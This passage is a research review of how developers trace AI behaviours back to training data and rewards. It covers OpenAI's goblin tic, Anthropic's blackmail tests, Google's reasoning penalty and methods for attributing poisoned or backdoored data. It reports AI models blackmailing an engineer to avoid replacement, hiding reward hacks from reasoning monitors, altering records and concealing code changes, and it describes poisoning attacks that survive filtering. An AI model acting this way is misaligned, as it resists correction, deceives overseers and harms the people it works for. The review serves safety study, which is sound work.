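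Changing the pretraining text would be a better test. If emergent misalignment depends on a type of character learned in pretraining, a model pretrained without text about malicious people should learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly malicious. If the cause is overlap between directions in the weights, the model should still become broadly malicious. Tice and colleagues found that stories of well-behaved AI did not protect their models from emergent misalignment, but those models were also trained on ordinary web text, which includes descriptions of malicious people. An easier test would repeat the security-course control in many models, using data matched for format and for distance from the test questions, so that only the apparent intent differs.

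## What have developers found when tracing the behaviour of their own models?

Developers usually notice something odd in a fully trained model and then have to work out which text or reward caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation like this in 2026. Google published one that started from a known mistake in training and looked for its effects.

### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the words became much more common with GPT-5.4,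 and OpenAI investigated again.

"Nerdy", an optional personality that ChatGPT users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. If the cause had been a general fashion for goblins on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities. But these numbers alone don't show that training was the cause, because Nerdy came with a prompt that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and that prompt might have been enough to produce the goblins.

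OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, some answers mentioned goblins or gremlins and others didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher.

Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so perhaps the reward never favoured the word itself. This would make little difference to the result. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers contain "goblin", with an average reward of $r_g$, and that the others average $r_o$. Under plain policy gradient, the push towards answers with goblins is

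$$p\,(r_g - \bar{r}) = p(1-p)(r_g - r_o)$$

because the overall average is $\bar{r} = p\,r_g + (1-p)\,r_o$. Only the difference in average reward matters, whatever the reason for it. A word that merely tends to occur in playful answers will spread along with the playfulness.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to users without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A simple explanation is that training added the same amount to the log-odds of writing "goblin" in every context, which would multiply the frequency of a rare word by about the same factor everywhere. For example, it might rise from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit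 had transferred from the Nerdy training. That is likely, although another reward in the same run could also have raised both rates.

Training on reused answers could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI fine-tunes models partly on answers that models wrote during reinforcement learning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

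OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppresses mentions of goblins.

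The relapse shows that the Nerdy prompt was not the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. OpenAI could separate them by training one model without the reward and another without the creature words in its fine-tuning data. It reported no such experiment, and no results for a model trained entirely after the fixes. The reward is still a convincing cause of the increase, since several kinds of evidence point to it and the mechanism is simple. It doesn't explain why the model wrote about goblins at all, because a reward can only amplify what a model already writes occasionally.

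### Blackmail in a fictional company

Fortune (2025) reported a more serious case at Anthropic in May. Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's newest models, often resorted to blackmail in a test. The testers placed it in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

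Anthropic later ran scenarios like this on sixteen models from various developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports blackmail rates in one scenario of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The scenario was deliberately constrained, and Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use. The high rates across companies suggest that the cause wasn't a mistake specific to Anthropic, though a scenario that invites blackmail could produce high rates even in models that differ in many ways.

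In May 2026 Anthropic published its explanation in a short public post and a longer technical one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post, describe three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had left a gap. It hadn't taught Claude how to behave in situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

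They think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it worked on its own and could send emails.

Some of the evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and that safety training affects its behaviour less when the main character isn't Claude.

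To test the first hypothesis, Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training that focused on alignment data. The public post *Teaching Claude why* reports that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If this training had been encouraging blackmail, the rate of misbehaviour should have risen.

Kutasov and colleagues also count improvements during reinforcement learning as evidence against the second hypothesis. But all the environments in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether reinforcement learning on coding or other capability tasks makes blackmail more likely. The second hypothesis has therefore had a much weaker test than the first.

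### Which training data helped?

Anthropic first tried the obvious remedy. It generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept only the answers in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

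| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic generated two sets of answers. For the second, it prompted ethical reasoning by adding an instruction, such as to operate openly within society's rules, which it removed before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also considered why behaving otherwise would be wrong.

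In the "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice from the model, which has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios resembling the tests. This depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

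Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. Many of the stories described difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety-training chats also made models improve slightly faster on the tests, although the tools were useless for the tasks. This fits the idea of a gap particularly well, because the added material contained nothing about blackmail or how an AI should behave, and only made the training a little more like the situations in which Claude had failed.

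### Does a remedy that works reveal the cause?

Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ..." (quoted in Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious on this point, writing only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

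If text about evil AI is the source, Claude would have blackmailed less without it. But Anthropic added new documents and stories instead of removing that text. The rate fell from 65% to 19%, which divides the odds of blackmail by about eight, and the new text could have had this effect whatever caused the blackmail. The success of the difficult advice is another reason for caution, because it doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had given too little advice about other people's dilemmas.

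The blackmail could also come from other pretraining text, such as novels and news reports, which contain plenty of blackmail by humans. In an example from the technical post, a model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do this if the company shuts it down, and that the affair gives it leverage. A model could learn to reason like this from any text about people who pursue a goal ruthlessly, even if its training data contained no stories about evil machines.

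Testing the claim properly would require pretraining with and without the text in question. Tice and colleagues experimented on much smaller models and found that filtering out discussion of AI helped, but adding stories of misaligned AI made no difference on the separate set of questions. Their results support a role for text about AI in general more than they support Anthropic's specific claim.

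Anthropic's preferred hypothesis is that the model learned something in pretraining that made blackmail likely, and that safety training failed to suppress it in this setting. If either part had been missing, there would have been little or no blackmail, so neither is the sole source. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, though these models presumably also trained on internet text with many portrayals of evil AI. Such text is therefore not enough to produce the behaviour when later training covers the situation. The gap in safety training is also more useful for a developer to know about, because closing it is much easier than changing the text on the internet.

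Google DeepMind has tested more directly which phase of training produces a behaviour. Its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* lists a study that compared finished Gemini models with pretrained ones given only supervised fine-tuning. Most of the safety-related properties measured seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. Running the blackmail test on checkpoints from each phase of Claude Opus 4's training would similarly show when the behaviour appeared, but not which text caused it.

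Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can improve its results on that test without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training instead. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes four other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

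### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs of reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

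According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in suspicious words therefore greatly exaggerates the fall in open hacking. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for those words would have seen a big improvement while the model was hacking more.

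In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the reward, the suspicious words stayed about as frequent throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the earlier run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because models can find more shortcuts as training goes on even without such a penalty. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

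Other companies have made similar mistakes. OpenAI reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models. It found no clear harm to monitoring, but couldn't rule out subtler effects and expects that enough pressure would do damage. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. Google's run demonstrates the danger, but nobody has established how much pressure is needed to cause harm.

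### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Google has the strongest causal evidence of the three companies, because it could compare its training run with one that lacked the suspected cause. It also had the easiest problem, since it already knew about the penalty and only had to look for its effects. OpenAI had to start from the goblins and search for their cause, and it found a specific reward that favoured them. Anthropic tested its remedies more thoroughly than OpenAI did, but its claim about evil AI in internet text has the least direct support of the three explanations.

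Outsiders could discover some of these behaviours but not trace them. Users noticed the goblins, and people outside Anthropic could give Claude a similar blackmail scenario. But only the developers could compare reward scores, search the fine-tuning data or repeat part of the training.

An outside review can still help. OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its post about graded reasoning and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood's reviewer welcomes this and argues that AI companies will increasingly need outsiders to judge whether they have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

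## Which tools exist for complex behaviours, and what is missing?

OpenAI looked for the source of the goblins by having a language model compare answers from training. This is the simplest way to trace a complex behaviour, and it doesn't require access to the weights of the model being studied. Newer methods also use that model's internals. Most of them represent the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations and search for training examples that push the activations in that direction.

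### Reading the data with a judge

A developer describes the behaviour to a second language model, the judge, which scores every training example for how strongly it shows that behaviour. The developer then removes or replaces the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), say that simple techniques like this can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents.

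But a model can learn something other than what an example shows, and what it learns can depend on the rest of the data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Given that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples without the instruction, so that reward hacking made up only 20% of the data, this rate rose to 16%. The rate under an ordinary prompt didn't change.

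They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose that a model's tendency to misbehave is $3a$ when it sees a coding task, plus $b$ when it sees the instruction. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

$$3a + b = 1$$

Regularisation favours small weights, and without the clean examples, the solution with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. The instruction therefore adds only 0.1 on an unrelated question. The clean examples contain the task without the instruction and show no misbehaviour, so including them forces $a$ to 0 and therefore $b$ to 1, and the instruction then triggers misbehaviour everywhere. A judge would give the clean examples the lowest scores, even though the backdoor doesn't form without them.

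### Projecting the data onto a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues screen data with the model's own activations. The method has three steps:

1. Have the model answer the same questions under opposing prompts, for example one that asks it to be evil and one that asks it to be kind.
2. Average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference, $v$, is the persona vector.
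3. For each training example, with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, have the model write its own answer $y'$ before fine-tuning. Then compare the two answers along $v$:

$$s = v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over an answer, and the score $s$ is called the projection difference. A high $s$ means that the training answer is more evil, as measured by the vector, than the answer the model would have written on its own.

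The second term matters when the prompt itself calls for the trait. Suppose a villain's speech in a story measures 5 along $v$, and the model's own version measures 4.8. A piece of bad medical advice measures 2, and the model's own answer measures 0.5. The advice would change the model more, because it differs from the model's own answer by 1.5, while the speech differs by only 0.2. A version called the vector filter takes less compute because it drops the second term, so the model doesn't have to write any answers. But it would rank the speech first, because the speech has the higher raw value.

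Both versions use the model as it is before fine-tuning, so developers can screen a dataset without training on it. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* builds on persona vectors and checks its results by editing the dataset and retraining the model.

### From resemblance to influence

A persona vector measures how much an example resembles the behaviour. An influence function estimates what training on the example would do, but it usually starts from a single answer, and much of that answer may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues combine the two in a method they call Concept Influence. They keep the influence function but replace the log-probability of an answer with the activation along $v$:

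$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\left(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

The test input $x_{\text{test}}$ includes an answer in which the fine-tuned model shows the trait.

In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. They grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder feature. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, which fits the behaviour much better.

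The projection difference turns out to be a rough approximation of the same formula. One first treats the inverse Hessian as if it were the identity, and then ignores how a change learned on one input carries over to another. What remains is

$$-v^\top\nabla_a\,\ell(z)$$

which is how far training on $z$ would push that example's own activations along $v$. The gap between the training answer and the model's own answer is a stand-in for this push.

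To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school maths with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest or lowest ranked, retrained, and had a judge score the models for traits such as evil. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples. For the two slower methods, this excludes the time spent computing the inverse Hessian.

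| Method | Seconds | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | Good on opinions and medical advice, sometimes failed completely on maths |
| Projection difference | 142 | Good on opinions and medical advice, less reliable than influence functions on maths |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | Better on maths, but worse than the vector methods for the Llama model |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Best on all four datasets for evil in the Qwen model |

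The simple methods did well when the bad examples looked like the behaviour in the test. They failed on maths, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways. But developers most need a tool for finding these less obvious causes.

On ordinary data, the method that needed the least compute worked best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The saving in data is impressive. The safety result is less so, because the evil scores differ by less than two points and training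 on less data lowers the evil score anyway.

### Building a simple model of refusal

A persona vector reduces a behaviour to a single direction. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses many features and fits a formula that predicts the behaviour from them. It then estimates how each training example would change the formula. The test case was refusal in Llama 3.2 3B:

1. Run the model on several thousand prompts and record the activity of 75 sparse autoencoder features that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.
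2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from these features. With the features in a table $X$ and the log-probabilities in $Y$, the weights of the formula are $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$.
3. Take one training step on a single example, and measure how both the features and the log-probabilities change.
4. Calculate the resulting change, $\Delta W$, and score the example by $\Delta W \cdot W$. A positive score means that the example strengthens the existing formula.

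A training example can change a feature's weight by changing either the model's tendency to refuse or the feature's activity. Suppose a single feature has activity 1 and 2 on two prompts, and the model's tendency to refuse them is also 1 and 2. Ignoring $\lambda$, the weight is $(1+4)/(1+4) = 1$. If training raises the tendency to refuse the second prompt to 3, the weight becomes $7/5 = 1.4$. If training instead raises the feature's activity on that prompt to 4 without changing refusal, the weight falls to $9/17$, or about 0.53, and the feature predicts refusal less accurately than before.

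The researchers analysed 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many mainly affected features they were not meant to affect, and retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

The main weakness is the formula's accuracy. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was right 63.9% of the time and always guessing one outcome would have been right 50% of the time. Part of the problem is that the formula gives each feature only one weight, but a feature can have several meanings. For example, one feature responds both to requests for conspiracy stories and to requests for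 email subject lines. If the formula barely predicts refusal, an example's effect on the formula is weak evidence about its effect on refusal.

### Finding a trait that nobody can see

The hardest test so far uses data in which a reader cannot see the cause of the behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that works regardless of which model writes the data and which model trains on it. The planted trait survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The researchers say that nobody can filter out the poisoned data, even if they know exactly how it was poisoned.

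Rosser and colleagues used these datasets to test several new methods. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post, gives the results. The datasets contained answers to ordinary requests from a teacher model that favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and a filter had removed open references to the subject. Each poisoned answer was paired with a clean answer to the same request, generated without the hidden preference. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

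One method, GradDiff, searches for the trait without a description of it. It returned features labelled US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. An alternative method, ActDiff, gave less clearly related labels. GradDiff's result is impressive for data that looks harmless, but its labels describe themes rather than the preferences themselves. An investigator who didn't already know the answer would struggle to infer "likes Reagan" from "US politics".

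Other methods rank individual documents once the trait is known. MAGIC estimates each document's effect by differentiating through the training run, and SwapMagic chooses which documents to swap for their twins. The table shows how often the student mentioned the subject. With all the poisoned data, the rate was 63%.

| Selection method | After cleaning 1% of the poisoned data | After poisoning half of a clean dataset |
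|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |

The poison's effect was therefore spread much less evenly across the documents than it seemed. The half of the poisoned documents that SwapMagic chose had slightly more effect than the full set, so some of the others probably weakened the trait. In this case, the compute-intensive methods found something that a judge could not.

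But real developers rarely have a clean counterpart for every document, and the methods took a lot of compute. Rosser and colleagues call the task unrealistically favourable because it is unusually easy to estimate how small changes affect this training run. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

Results for behaviours that nobody planted are also discouraging. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many standard attribution methods on an OLMo model's fine-tuning data. They targeted habits such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples the methods selected often had very little effect.

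Google DeepMind suggests in its work on hereditary traits that a model may use all of its fine-tuning data to infer which assistant it is supposed to be, and then take on other traits it associates with that assistant from pretraining. Filtering out the examples that show a trait would leave plenty of evidence about the assistant's identity, so the model could still acquire the trait. If this is right, even a perfect ranking of the fine-tuning examples would miss part of the cause.

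### What a sufficient tool would need

A tool that could reliably trace flattery or blackmail to its origins would have to do several things that no current method does together:

| Need | Nearest existing work | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to patterns and groups | Grouping examples by autoencoder feature | Groups reflect visible meaning, and their effects depend on other data |
| A usable measure of the behaviour | Persona vectors and average scores of sampled answers | The same score can reflect different motives |
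| Coverage of every training phase | Comparing models before and after a phase | No method traces a behaviour through text, examples and rewards together |
| Small models that predict large ones | Retraining models of different sizes on the same changes to the data | Complex behaviours may not appear in small models |
| Tests with planted causes | Poisoned datasets and models with implanted behaviours | Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones |
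| Error bars and controls | Comparison with randomised networks | No agreed control for attribution scores |
| Access to data, checkpoints and logs | Open model families | Outsiders lack these for the most capable models |

Grouping is the most promising way to deal with redundant documents. Kowal and colleagues tested it by deleting every example that activated the most influential features. Deleting groups chosen with Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than deleting groups chosen with ordinary influence functions, especially when the deletions covered between 25% and 80% of the data. But autoencoder features would probably not group together number sequences that transmit a love of owls. Clarke and colleagues also found in experiments that a group's effect can reverse when its neighbours change.

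Researchers can measure a behaviour with a persona vector or with an average over sampled answers. The vector is easy to differentiate, but it can change without the behaviour changing. The average measures the behaviour directly but takes far more compute. Researchers could use the vector to rank the data, then retrain the model and check the result with sampled answers, as Kowal and colleagues did.

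Researchers could study several training phases together by varying all of them in one experiment. Two versions each of the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the rewards give eight combinations, and training a model on each combination from five random starting points would take 40 runs. This would show, for instance, whether blackmail requires both a certain kind of pretraining text and a gap in safety training. The experiment would be affordable only with small models.

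### Do small models predict large ones?

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025) found that changes to the training data generally affect the predictions of small and large language models in highly correlated ways. That supports using small models to find influential data for large ones. But language models of every size predict text, whereas a very small model can't work as an agent and discover that an engineer is having an affair. Even for simpler traits, whether results transfer between models can depend on the model family, as it did for the style bias in *Patterning in Practice*.

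Some influences don't transfer between two runs of the same model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers that no teacher model had written. They estimated which numbers pushed a model towards naming a certain favourite animal, such as the elephant, and which pushed it away. They then trained a new copy, but not on the numbers that pushed away from elephants, and it came to prefer elephants. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and also between random seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. Such an influence is real but specific to one run, and a small stand-in model could not have predicted it.

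### Tests that are hard to pass by accident

Researchers can check a tool against a known answer by planting the cause of a behaviour themselves. Anthropic describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty. Their makers also trained them not to confess. Since the makers know which data implanted each behaviour, researchers could also use these models to test attribution methods.

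Kowal and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained a model with 33 million parameters to write hostile text whenever a trigger appeared, and used a crosscoder to find features that had formed during that training. Without knowing the trigger, they could use these features to rank the poisoned examples above the others almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946 out of 1. The poisoned examples were very distinctive, though, and many consisted of the same hostile phrase over and over.

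Implanted behaviours can also be too easy to find because narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and found that their activations differed consistently, even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference back to the activations made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. A tool could therefore pass a test on implanted behaviours by detecting that trace, which an ordinary training run on varied data might not leave. Mixing the planted examples with general chat data, as Anthropic did for some behaviours in related work, makes the test more realistic. Planting the cause in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did, is better still but much more expensive.

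A tool also needs to avoid false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because it did not correct for the huge number of spots it had checked. The same can happen when testing features. The autoencoder in the refusal study has 12,288 features, so testing each at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 614 false findings by chance. A simple correction is to require a significance level of $0.05/12{,}288$, or about four in a million.

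Correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, presumably because random layers preserve some information about which words a review contains. The result was real, but it showed nothing about what a model learns in training. Earlier work had also found apparently meaningful sparse autoencoder features in random transformers, which is a worry for any attribution method that starts from such features.

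The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and report only results that exceed that baseline. For attribution, one could also replace the persona vector with a random direction, or apply the method to a model that doesn't show the behaviour. If the top documents from these controls look just as convincing, the original top documents don't explain the behaviour. Repeating the analysis over several training runs would give error bars and show which causes recur and which are specific to one run.

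Several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well, and controls and error bars can't tell them apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem. Only more targeted interventions can separate such explanations. When the explanations concern training data, this means retraining on versions of the data for which they predict different outcomes.

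### Access to the training run

Most of these tests require the training data, and many require checkpoints or the ability to retrain. For cases where only the final model is available, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, measure how sensitive that model is to an example, rather than how the example contributed to training. They do this by training the model further and averaging the results. This sensitivity is well defined, but like other scores computed on a finished model, it can miss documents that mattered early in training.

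For reinforcement learning, investigators would also need logs of the prompts, the model's answers and the score for each answer, like those OpenAI used to trace the goblins. Developers could keep these logs even if they share them only with selected outside reviewers.

### Modelling how motivations develop

All the methods so far start from documents or rewards and estimate what each contributed. A proposal called developmental cognitive interpretability would instead start from the system's motivations and model how they develop during training. Such a model might describe, for example, how a tendency to do what users want competes with a tendency to do what the grader rewards, and which kinds of training favour one over the other.

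A model of motivations would suit behaviours that no document contains. It could also distinguish two AI models that act alike for different reasons, if researchers can measure those reasons separately. The tests that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3 are a first step, since they measured the grader's influence on the model at several checkpoints. Apollo Research's mathematical framework for reinforcement learning could supply equations for how such an influence grows. Researchers could test whether a model of motivations predicts anything by using the early checkpoints to forecast how the grader's influence will change under two different mixtures of tasks, and then training on both.
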